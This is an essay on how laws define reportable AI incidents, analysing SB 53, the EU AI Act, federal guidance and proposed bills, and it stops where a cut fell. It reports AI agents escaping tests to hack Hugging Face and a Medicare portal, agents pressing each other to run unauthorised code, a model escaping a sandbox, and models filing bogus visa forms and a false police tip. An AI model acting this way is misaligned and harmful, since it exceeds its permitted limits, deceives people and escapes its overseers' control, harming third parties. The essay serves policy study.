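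California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said he believed the hack would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier and tougher bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

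### Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

None of the four harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits neatly. Nobody died or fell ill. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that it would legally count as critical infrastructure, and the damage was not irreversible. Serious harm to property is arguable. Hugging Face had to spend money replacing credentials across its systems and hiring outside forensic specialists, but a lawyer for OpenAI would argue that these costs are not property damage. Whether the clause on fundamental rights applies depends on whose private data the agents obtained. If it included personal data about people in the EU, a regulator could argue that the incident infringed data protection law.

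The EU's Code of Practice applies more directly, because OpenAI has signed it and signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A notice sent within a day of 20 July would have easily met that deadline. A stricter official might count the five days from 5 July, when OpenAI opened its internal security incident. The deadline would then have been 10 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way.

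Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the hack had to be reported, because the Act's definition arguably does not cover it and the Commission's broader reading is only guidance. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The disagreement probably matters less for OpenAI, which reported anyway, than for the next developer, which might read the four harms in the Act's definition and decide not to report.

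A more basic objection is that the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue this puts testing entirely outside the Act. The exemption fits the unreleased research model fairly well, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well because that model appears to have been on the market already. Sol did play a small part in the incident, since OpenAI says that agents running on it copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

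### What the Commission has opened and what it plans

Reports conflict on how the Commission responded, mainly because writers use "investigation" for different things. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies.

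The spokesperson's version is the reliable one on the legal position. The AI Office has had the power to request information since 2 August, and using it does not open formal proceedings. The Commission had already sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies by late August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that in October the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent requests to both. The Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. These steps can be called investigating in the everyday sense, as Euronews did.

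On 6 December, formal proceedings were still only planned, and Bloomberg's sources expected them to open that month or in January. The proceedings might not settle the reporting question. The same sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and assessing risk is a separate obligation from reporting incidents. The Commission may also have to explain how powers that began on 2 August apply to an intrusion that ended on 13 July.

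### The federal definition

The US federal guidance came out three months after the hack, but its definition of a control incident easily fits the case. The agents took significant actions, nobody had instructed them to leave the test, and they compromised the limits OpenAI had set. The definition does not require harm, so it applies without an estimate of Hugging Face's losses.

OpenAI had told the models to hack targets inside the test, so their actions outside it were not instructed. A single exercise can include both instructed and uninstructed actions. KQED describes a test in which a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off system and send word once it was out. The model did so, then built itself a route to the wider internet, which it had not been told to do.

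The Hugging Face agents also instructed each other. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The guidance counts several agents working together as one agent, so an order from one to another should not take the incident outside the definition, although a lawyer might call it an outside instruction, like a prankster's hidden message on a web page.

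The biggest practical difference is timing. What OpenAI's team saw in late May already fits the federal definition, provided it was significant, because the agents had got past their operator's restrictions. A binding rule with the same wording could therefore have produced a report about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI might not have reported it even then, because the people who saw the warning did not get it to the leaders who handled the July outage. If the company couldn't inform its own security team, it would have struggled to inform a government.

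### A visa form, a false police tip and a Medicare portal

The other well-known cases of 2026 did less damage, and the harm-based laws miss them by a wider margin.

Anthropic's model filed its 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the company disclosed them in October, about five months after the first. The State Department processed none of them and said the model had never compromised its systems. Under SB 53, there was no injury and no sign that the model deceived its developer, and under the EU definition, there was no listed harm. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident as the federal guidance describes it, and the only real doubt is whether it was significant. The effects were trivial, but the model filed applications in two separate months, and a person who sent a government 20 bogus applications would expect to be questioned.

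In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew what had happened, so a deadline that runs from discovery would barely have shortened the delay. Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline but might have missed New York's 72-hour one.

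A false tip can send armed officers to a stranger's door, so this was a near miss. Small changes to the facts would have changed whether the laws applied. If officers had injured someone during a raid, the loss-of-control provision in California's SB 53 might have applied, assuming a court accepted the model as the cause. If they had arrested an innocent person without injuring them, SB 53 would not have required a report. If the same arrest had happened in Europe, the provider might have had to report it under the EU's clause on fundamental rights, which does not require an injury. The model did deceive the police, but SB 53 counts only deception of the developer.

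According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A short deadline that runs from discovery and allows an incomplete first report is designed to prevent this kind of delay. But the deadline applies only to events that the definition covers, and a definition that requires injury would not cover a breach of a statistics portal.

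| Event | SB 53 | EU definition of a serious incident | Federal control incident | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably not; the deception limb is arguable | Arguable; stronger under the Code of Practice | Yes | Eight days from the end of the intrusion to OpenAI's notice, one of them after OpenAI made the link |
| Visa applications | No | No | Yes, if significant | About five months from the first filing to public disclosure |
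| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | No, unless it led to an infringement of rights | Yes, if significant | About two months to detect, then a matter of days |
| Medicare portal | No, on what is public | Doubtful | Very likely | A month from discovery to telling the government |

These laws would also have sent any report to officials in California or Brussels rather than to the affected parties. The Philadelphia police and the Australian government would have had to rely on those officials to pass it on. A rule that covered both events could still have left them waiting unless it also required that they be notified, as data breach laws often do for affected parties.

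SB 53 did not cover several other incidents either. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Mission Local also lists incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the hijacking of a German website in May that Reuters traced to OpenAI's agents.

### A stress test on ten incidents

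All these events involve agents that broke out of their limits, so they say little about how the definitions handle other kinds of failure. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cover more ground. They designed a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then ran ten incidents through it. The framework draws on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and aviation. They considered 27 possible dimensions and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

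1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody extract its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
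5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The framework assigns each incident one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. For each case, the researchers asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

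Five incidents escalated:

- a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool;
- a flood of non-consensual sexual images from xAI's Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour;
- psychological harm among chatbot users;
- a Russian military intelligence campaign that used AI to write fake news;
- a network of more than 280 websites that fed Russian propaganda into the data that chatbots learn from.

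Two of the events produced alerts. In one, security researchers found an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens, which criminals could have used. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

The framework excluded the remaining three. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets fell under the military exclusion. The last was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, which was excluded because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger rather than a cause of it.

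The study uses the law as it stood in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident, which happened later. That incident would very likely have escalated at the third step, because OpenAI lost control of its agents. But even that step requires judgment. The researchers classify the coding agent's attack on the volunteer under loss of control, yet it resulted only in an alert, possibly because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

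From the exercise and a reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that they say cause authorities to miss incidents.

The problem most relevant to the events of 2026 is requiring confirmed harm for risks that a developer can see only before the harm occurs. A developer may know that its model helped someone with a nerve agent, or that somebody has copied its weights, and have no way of learning what happened next. Public health rules handle this by requiring some diseases to be reported as soon as they are detected. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues somewhat understate the problem in California because they quote the provision on weights from SB 53's Labor Code definition, which is broader than the definition that governs companies' reports.

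Judging each incident alone can also understate its severity. One fake image might score 2 or 3, while millions of them together might score 4 or 5. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a working equivalent. Such a rule might have made a difference in 2026, when agents from several developers broke out of tests within a few months of each other and every case looked too minor to report when judged separately. But no single developer could see all the cases in order to combine them.

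Some thresholds are also hard to apply. To use the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law and work out how a breach of each would appear in its logs. SB 53's figures are easy to check, but they exclude a wide range of less severe harm. The financial rules fall between these two. Their triggers include 100,000 affected clients, an outage of more than 24 hours and losses above €100,000, and an engineer could check most of them in an afternoon.

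The fourth pattern, which least resembles the Hugging Face case, is harm that has no start, no end and no single incident to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A duty to report incidents would apply to this either permanently, which is useless, or never. The researchers propose that developers instead report abnormal changes in the rate, much as banks monitor fraud losses. They concede that this requires agreed categories and reliable baselines, neither of which exists yet.

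The researchers tested their own framework, so five escalations out of ten do not mean that existing laws catch half of all incidents. Their criticisms of SB 53 and the AI Act come partly from reading the texts. They also chose the ten incidents and judged the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. At least two results look debatable. The paper reports that the Grok images and the psychological harm escalated at the severity step, which requires level 4, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The researchers consider escalation correct in both cases, and many people would agree, but the scale alone did not produce that result.

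A bigger weakness is that every incident in the sample was serious enough to attract attention. Although the study can show that a definition misses incidents, it can't show how many trivial events a broader one would include, which is what supporters of narrow definitions worry about most. Gomez and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with a wider range of participants. Adding a few dozen ordinary software bugs, without telling the assessors which were which, would also help.

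## What developers, officials and researchers disagree about

People disagree about at least six parts of a reporting definition, and a company can favor a broad rule on one and a narrow rule on another. Anthropic (2026) would require developers to report stolen model weights even if the theft hurts nobody, but a runaway model only if it injures someone. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training, but only for one kind of conduct, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

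### Harm done or harm risked

California's Office of Emergency Services is right that the legislature never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, but hardly anyone proposes that, so this is a weak defence of the threshold. Governor Newsom's office gave Mission Local a better argument, that the state can update SB 53 as threats change. The narrow threshold therefore need not be permanent.

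Supporters of narrow rules also worry about paperwork. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, but warns that routine filings could make the important ones harder to spot. It gives the example of the quarterly summary of internal risk assessments, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed. This objection is weaker for near-miss reports, because a company would file one only after something had happened.

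The Frontier Model Forum argues that a broad reporting duty could leave everyone knowing less. Its members already warn each other about weaknesses in their models. If telling a rival's safety team about a near miss could also trigger a legal duty to report it, a company's lawyers will want to approve every message, and the company will send fewer. This seems right, but the companies share those warnings with each other, so protecting those exchanges does little to help officials or the next company whose servers an agent breaks into.

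GovAI, by contrast, wants the law to require reports of near misses and independent investigations of the serious ones. It points out that the investigations of the Hugging Face incident produced concrete lessons but happened only because companies volunteered. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and on tracing an agent to whoever runs it, which would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

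Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has proposed a reporting duty that goes well beyond any American law in force. He describes it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access, even if the attempt failed. A separate clause covers near misses, but only where serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or a third party.

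That condition is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, because a safeguard that holds is partly good news. But officials would probably like to know if a developer's last safeguard stopped the same kind of escape forty times in a month, and the developer would have to report this only if the clause on evasion covered it.

The evasion clause has the opposite problem because it sets no minimum severity. A model's single clumsy attempt to get around a file permission during a coding job would arguably have to be reported. Outsiders don't know how often agents do this, so they can't say whether the bill would produce a few dozen reports a year or many thousands.

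### Events that stay inside the developer

The best reason to limit reporting to events that affect outsiders is that if an agent breaks into its own developer's server, the developer already knows and can fix the problem. OpenAI's August request was consistent with this limit, since OpenAI wanted the law to cover bypassing "a third party's security controls" and compromising that party's confidential information.

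OpenAI proposes a different way to deal with internal events. Its June blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have certified outside organisations periodically assess matters such as powerful internal deployments and the company's own monitoring. An assessor could notice patterns that no single report would reveal. But the attack on Hugging Face came only about six weeks after the first warning signs at OpenAI, so a periodic assessment would probably not have happened in time.

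GovAI argues for covering internal use because the same failures can begin there. Whether an agent's first escape stops at the company's own servers or reaches someone else's may depend on little more than how the company had set up its network at the time. An internal event can therefore be good evidence about an external one.

This dispute is nearly over for stolen weights. Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's blueprint and Moran's bill would all drop SB 53's condition that somebody must be hurt. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill from July 2026, would also drop it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California has little reason to keep its current rule when two leading developers and the sponsors of rival bills all want a wider one.

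### Whether testing counts

OpenAI's position on testing has changed the most. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom about the rules California was then considering. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter does not mention incident reporting, but the proposal would have affected it. A company that relied on the Code would have had to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which SB 53 does not require, although the reports would have gone to the EU. A company that relied on a federal agreement might have had no duty to report incidents, because the letter set no minimum terms for such agreements.

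In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed mandatory reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would have excluded the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face hack the following month. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to also cover models in training and evaluation.

OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor such models for serious incidents, along with stronger security during development. It did not expressly ask for a wider duty to report. Monitoring still matters for reporting, because a company that doesn't monitor its models will discover few incidents. But even if California added a matching duty to report, OpenAI's wording would cover few of the year's other events. For example, Anthropic's models filed bogus visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, but no one has said that they bypassed a security control to do so.

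The case for excluding tests is that safety teams are supposed to try to make models misbehave. If they had to report to the government every lie they provoked, they would have a reason to test less aggressively. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both keep California's exclusion for deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The case for including test incidents is that, in 2026, incidents that began in tests repeatedly had effects outside them. Matias and Zhang also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives it an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. If so, bad behaviour seen in a test may understate the problem, which is a reason to take it more seriously.

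Moran's bill excludes from reporting any behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, provided the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. The second condition is good in principle, because officials should hear about tests that predict real misconduct. The first looks like a mistake. A company that tries every day to trick its own released model into misbehaving, as a careful company should, would have to report every success.

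### One event or many small ones

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count casualties and damage "in a single incident". Suppose an agent that manages home heating ruins a $250 pump in each of five million homes. The damage comes to $1.25 billion, which passes the $1 billion threshold if this is one incident and comes nowhere near it if it is five million. (The agent would also have to meet the other conditions for a catastrophic risk.)

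The practical argument for treating each event as a separate incident is that a reporting deadline needs a start date. Without one, a company can't be late. Gomez and colleagues, however, want assessors to combine incidents with a common root cause, and the OECD's definition of an AI incident already includes a "series of events". Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's unsolved problems. Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications in two separate months, which could reasonably be counted as one incident, two or twenty.

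Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's blueprint addresses the point. This dispute may be the easiest of these to resolve, because a rule could require both prompt reports of single events and periodic counts of recurring ones.

### Frontier models or every agent

Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says in a statement from his office that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models to avoid undermining innovation. His cosponsor Representative Franklin describes the targets as a "handful of companies" and not startups, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Another, practical argument for this limit is that a large developer has logs and staff who can read them, while a freight broker that recently downloaded an agent may have neither.

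But computation is a poor guide to which models will cause trouble. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, think computation thresholds can't account for agents at all. They would look at how autonomous a system is, which tools it can use and where it is deployed. They report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

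Matias and Zhang also argue that reporting should span the whole supply chain, with infrastructure that makes it easy. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't see what the model does on other people's computers, so a duty that falls only on the original developer will miss those incidents however low the threshold is. They are probably right about this gap, but it is less certain that a legal duty would fill it. A small business that doesn't understand what its agent did can't report it accurately, and officials would struggle to find the businesses that didn't report.

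Some proposals include part of what they want. Moran's bill would have the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds based on capability or other measures, and would cover companies that substantially modify a model. Anthropic accepts in its framework that thresholds based on capability may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

### Where to set the figures

An earlier version of New York's law set the casualty figure at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version adopted California's figure of more than 50, and the FRONTIER Act's is nearly the same. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill privately in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. That bill also refers to more than 50 people or $1 billion, but those figures determine when the government may block a model, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) explains.

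Blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars, while filing a report takes some staff time, so the right threshold for each is probably not the same number of potential deaths.

High thresholds do keep the mandatory channel clear for emergencies, and a number is easy for companies to understand. DLA Piper (2025) records broad industry criticism of the EU's definition of a serious incident because so many of its terms are vague or undefined. Clarity doesn't justify a high number, though, since a lower one would be just as clear. Nobody seems to have published a calculation that favours 50 over 20 or 100.

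### How the proposals compare

Anthropic says that its draft bill represents the proposals in its June framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a requirement for outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they find an imminent risk in one of the listed categories. The 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment, so an assessment could take three months without breaching the deadline. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) credits the draft with ways of handling containment failure but considers it much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

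The June framework is a clearer guide to what Anthropic thinks developers themselves should report. It repeats most of California's definition but removes the injury condition for stolen weights. The 15 days start when a developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not yet confirmed it. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, but only at companies with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, although the framework would not have required it to report either.

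| | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and some attempts |
| Lost control, nobody hurt | No, unless the deception limb applies | As in SB 53 | Probably, as "dangerous model behavior" | Yes | Yes, if the model tried to evade control |
| Testing | Covered, except elicited deception | As in SB 53 | Deployed models only | As in SB 53 for deception | Covered, with a qualified exclusion |
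| Near misses | No separate duty | No separate duty | No separate duty | No separate duty | Yes, if the developer's safeguards did not prevent the harm |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days | None stated | None stated in the summary | 7 days |

Google and Meta do not appear to have published positions on the threshold. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which wants narrow and precise triggers, but membership is weak evidence of a company's view, because Anthropic and OpenAI are also members and have since endorsed reporting duties that are wider than California's in some respects. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code is not much better evidence, because the Code covers much more than incidents.

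### Do people classify the same incident alike?

All these proposals assume that different people will apply a definition in roughly the same way, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Sidhu and colleagues write that reasonable parties may classify the same AI incident differently, and that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts several classification schemes for that reason. This is an assumption behind the database's design, not a measured result. None of the schemes covers the full database, which limits what comparing them can show.

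Wei and Heim found no consensus on what "incident" means as of July 2025. Experts write different definitions, but that doesn't show whether they would apply the same definition differently. The closest thing to evidence on that is the Hugging Face incident, where lawyers reading the same EU text disagreed about whether OpenAI had to report. It is a single case, and people argued about it partly because it was hard to decide.

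No one seems to have published how often assessors agree on which incidents the legal definitions cover. Researchers could measure this with little effort by giving a hundred incident descriptions to several assessors, asking which ones each law covers, and comparing the answers.

They would have to correct for chance agreement, because reportable incidents are rare and assessors will agree on most cases by default. Suppose two assessors each mark 10 of the 100 events as reportable, and agree on 90 events overall. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement on average, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both assessors chose the same five events, and each chose five that the other rejected. If a company's lawyers judged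 events like the first assessor and a regulator judged them like the second, they would disagree about two-thirds of the events that either thought reportable.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

Several of the disagreements are about facts. More evidence could show how many reports a near-miss rule would generate, whether misbehaviour in tests predicts misbehaviour in use, whether agents built on smaller models cause much harm, and whether companies test less aggressively or share less when they have to report more. If the evasion clause in Moran's bill produced 50,000 reports a year, most of its supporters would presumably want to add a severity threshold. The argument about noise would be much weaker if the clause produced only 60.

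California's law won't supply much of this evidence, because a narrow rule mostly produces reports of events that meet its definition. Reason Foundation hopes the reports will give legislators the information they need to refine the law. But if the Office of Emergency Services received no reports in a year, that could mean that nothing happened, that a great deal happened just below the threshold, or that companies ignored the law.

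Other disagreements are about values. Evidence can't settle whether five million ruined pumps matter as much as one ruined power station, or whether the public is entitled to hear about a model that escaped and did no damage. Whether to spare small firms the burden of reporting is also partly a value judgement, because the people an agent harms might not care how large its developer was.

Many disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing and reading one near-miss report takes $20,000 of staff time, and that one report in 50,000 prevents a $1 billion disaster. The expected benefit per report is also $20,000, so the rule breaks even. Someone who thinks the rate is one in 5,000 will consider the rule clearly worthwhile, though evidence could in principle change their mind. Others can accept every factual estimate and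 still want the rule because the disaster would kill people, which they consider far worse than a $1 billion loss. The numerical thresholds depend mostly on value judgments like this, and a legislature will have to choose them without waiting for research.

### How far to discount a developer's view

Developers also have a stake in the definition. A wide one exposes them to more fines and embarrassment, and one that suits one company's systems may burden its rivals. OpenAI's August request shows how hard developers' motives can be to judge. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, a chief executive, says that smaller competitors may not be able to afford the safeguards OpenAI wants the law to require. OpenAI says that such measures have caused it "great cost and delays". The request also came a month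 after its agents had hacked another company, when it had good reason to want to look responsible.

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, objects that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode mocked OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53, but he welcomed the request for regulation because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. His approach seems right, since a self-interested company can still have a good argument, and people can check without trusting the Frontier Model Forum whether many trivial reports would hide the serious ones.

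A developer's stake in a rule matters more when it asks others to take its word. A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a company would be 90% likely to call a broad rule unworkable if it were unworkable, and 80% likely if it were not. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely to be true should then raise that estimate only to about 53% after hearing it. By the same reasoning, a company's support for a rule that is likely to hurt it deserves more weight. Anthropic's proposal on stolen weights is a decent example, since the company would have to report any theft of its own weights, which would be humiliating. Its decision to keep the injury condition for loss of control deserves less weight, because that condition would have spared it from reporting its own incidents, although it may simply have copied California's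 wording.

Officials also have a stake. Newsom's office is defending a law he signed. Senator Wiener wrote the vetoed bill that he says would have covered the Hugging Face hack, and he was running for Congress with donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also influenced SB 53, the law now in force. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic gave technical assistance on it and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a trade group, though this doesn't show that either shaped the definition of an incident.

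Developers hold most of the relevant facts, so it would be a mistake to ignore them, but it would also be a mistake to accept their summaries without checking. If a developer says that a near-miss rule would produce thousands of worthless reports, officials can ask it to apply the proposed definition to last month's logs, report the count, and let someone else classify a random sample of the events counted.

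## What a shared definition settles even when it is not the best one

Developers and officials will probably keep disagreeing about thresholds however much evidence they collect, because they disagree partly about values. One argument for fixing a definition in law anyway is that everyone gains from using the same one, whichever it is. Where this coordination benefit is large, an authority can help people just by choosing, as it does when it decides which side of the road they drive on. The argument is sound for driving but only partly sound for incident reports, because developers want other things besides agreement.

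### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are each choosing a definition for their incident records. Alder prefers a broad definition that counts any escape from the operator's limits, while Birch prefers a narrow one that counts only escapes that hurt somebody. Both also want to compare records and learn from each other's failures, which they can do only if they count the same events. In this table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Alder, and the second is its value to Birch.

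| | Birch uses the broad definition | Birch uses the narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder uses the broad definition** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alder uses the narrow definition** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Birch uses the broad definition, Alder gets 3 by matching it and 0 by not matching. If Alder uses the broad definition, Birch gets 2 by matching it and 0 by not matching. Once both use it, neither gains by switching alone, so the outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium). The narrow definition is stable for the same reason. The total is 5 either way, so the payoffs are no basis for preferring one outcome to the other.

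Left to themselves, the two companies may do badly. If each insists on its favourite, both get 0. In a third equilibrium, they choose at random, each picking its own favourite 60% of the time. They then match only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and each can expect 1.2. Each would get 2 if they agreed on the other's favourite, but each would rather the other gave in.

An authority can end this by announcing a choice. If it announces the narrow definition, Alder expects Birch to use it, so Alder does best by using it too. Announcing the broad definition works equally well. The authority doesn't need to threaten a fine or know anything about AI. It could choose by tossing a coin, which would be worth 2.5 to each company on average.

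### Reasons to follow a rule one disagrees with

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Alder already has a reason to match Birch, but it can't do so by thinking harder about which definition is better, because Birch has thought hard too and reached a different answer. Following an announced choice therefore meets Raz's condition, at least for the records they want to share. Alder doesn't have to believe that events outside the definition are harmless, and its engineers may well know more about that than the authority does.

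Raz did not think that this gives the law any special standing. Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, quotes Raz's example of keeping a river clean. Raz accepts that law helps by making public what the scheme is and what it requires of people. But he holds that their moral reason to take part is that others are cooperating, and that "it matters not at all" whether a law, a campaign or mere habit led those others to cooperate. On that view, if nearly every developer used the OECD's definition of an incident, Alder would have the same reason to use it with or without a statute.

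Finnis replies with the example of a farmer on the riverbank who thinks the clean-water policy is bad for the country as well as for him. He argues that a statute gives the farmer a reason to comply that neither a campaign nor his neighbours' having stopped polluting does. The farmer depends on the same legal system to stop people burning down his buildings and to make buyers pay for his crops. He also expects others to obey when his side wins a vote, so it would be unfair to obey only the laws he likes. A developer is in a similar position, since it relies on the law to punish anyone who steals its model weights. Unlike the game, this argument explains why a company should follow a definition when it gains nothing from matching. But it is doubtful how much the duty would influence a company in practice, and it may be slight even in theory. In *Coercion and the Prima Facie Duty to Obey the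 Law*, Crowe argues for "at least a weak" duty to obey in a legal system that is minimally just and effective.

Jeremy Waldron sees disagreement as the reason for having law. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. He thinks a majority vote can supply one while respecting the losers, because it gives each person's view equal weight. If he is right, legislatures have no reason to wait until developers agree on a threshold. However, the argument applies only where people really need a common course. Drivers clearly do, but a common definition of an AI incident achieves little if nobody is going to compare or pool incident records.

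The legal scholars Alexander and Schauer (2000) argue in *Defending Judicial Supremacy* that other officials should follow the US Supreme Court's interpretations of the Constitution even when they believe the Court is mistaken. They think one of law's main functions is to provide "settlement for settlement's sake", so that people who can't agree on what is right can still agree on whose decision to act on. People can follow a decision and still argue against it. A driver can keep to 55 miles an hour while publicly condemning any limit below 70, and a developer can report under California's definition while lobbying to change it.

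In *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (2026), an essay on his work with Schauer, Alexander explains why lawmakers may be right to punish people who break a rule in good faith, including some who were morally right to break it. If everyone who thinks an exception is justified makes one, too many of them will be wrong. This seems especially true of incident reports, because the people who decide that an event isn't worth reporting usually work for the company the report would embarrass.

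### Whether the rule has to be binding

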